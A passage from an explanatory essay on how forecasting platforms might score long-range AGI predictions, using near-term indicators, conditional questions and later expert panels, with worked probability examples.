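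The people who best predicted others' forecasts may have understood the arguments better. But if people tend to assume that others agree with them, those with common views will predict others well just by holding those views. The median superforecaster gave a risk of 1%, so somebody who said 30% and expected others to agree would predict badly even if 30% were right. This tendency can't fully explain who predicted best, because the best predictors among the experts gave a risk well below the experts' median of 6%. Still, like other weights based on meta-predictions, this measure would favor anyone who had memorized the published medians.

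### Near-term indicators

A platform can also replace the distant question with one that resolves sooner. The simplest substitute is a question about a near-term indicator, such as a benchmark score next year. Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, ran a tournament of this kind from December 2018 to December 2019. It drew 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the crowd's average Brier score as 0.146, though many questions had not yet resolved.

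Such questions measure how well people predict progress on particular tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using them to compare groups of forecasters. It cites an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were better calibrated. But according to the review, using such track records to weight long-term forecasts is an unsolved problem, and finding indicators that predict later capabilities is a priority.

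Suppose the crowd gives a 60% chance that AI will reach a certain threshold on a benchmark by 2028. It also gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 if AI reaches the threshold and 30% if it doesn't, which makes the overall chance 36%. In 2028 the platform can score the 60% forecast. The 40% and 30% forecasts express how much the benchmark result should change the forecast of AGI, but the platform can't score them until AGI arrives or 2035 passes. Even if both are right, reaching the threshold should raise the forecast of AGI only from 36% to 40%.

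### Conditional questions

The 40% and 30% are answers to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. These questions make people state how they think an indicator relates to the milestone, and the platform can use the answers to check whether a person's forecasts are consistent. But the questions don't resolve any sooner than the milestone, and a forecast gets no score if its condition never comes true.

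They also measure association, which people can easily mistake for cause. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when many people are dying. Deaths may therefore be higher with a mandate than without one, even if mandates save lives.

The same could happen with a law to slow AI development. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast and a 70% chance that it will be slow:

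| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 without the law | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 with the law | 70% | 10% |

The law lowers the chance of AGI by ten points whether progress is fast or slow. But an accurate forecaster would give a 51% chance of AGI by 2035 if the law passes and 32% if it doesn't, because the law is much more likely to pass when progress is fast.

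Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That is the right question for estimating the policy's effect, but it usually has no outcome to score, so the platform would have to rely on reciprocal scoring or a similar method.

### Resolution by a later panel

A third substitute is the opinion of a later panel. In 2030, for example, a platform could ask 50 experts for the probability of AGI by 2040 and score the forecasts that people made in 2026 against the panel's average. Forecasters would get a score after four years instead of fourteen, and the panel would have four more years of evidence than they did.

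Under a Brier score, forecasters do best by entering the probability they expect the panel to give on average. This equals their own belief only if they trust the panel to be unbiased. Someone who believes 30%, but expects the panel to say 45% because experts will be too excited about the latest models, should enter 45%. Panel resolution therefore measures how well people predict expert opinion, and nobody has shown that expert opinion in 2030 will be a good guide to 2040.

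The most relevant experiment suggests that people respond to this kind of reward. Lehmann, Atanasov and others found in 2025 that people forecast unlikely events about as accurately when rewarded for matching a combination of other people's forecasts as when rewarded using the Brier score, and more accurately than when offered no reward. The other forecasts came from the same period, however, so the experiment didn't test whether people can predict what a panel will think several years later.

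A later panel could also increase the reward for copying. If its members look up the Community Prediction before answering, forecasters who copied it years earlier may score well, provided it hasn't moved much. Hiding the prediction while the panel answers would help only a little when the number is as well known as the AGI median.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that methods like these may bring modest gains and may help only with forecasts one to five years ahead. A platform could test panel resolution directly within that range by asking in 2026 about AI milestones due by 2029, having a panel give probabilities in 2027, and checking in 2029 whether the people who best predicted the panel's probabilities had also best predicted the outcomes.
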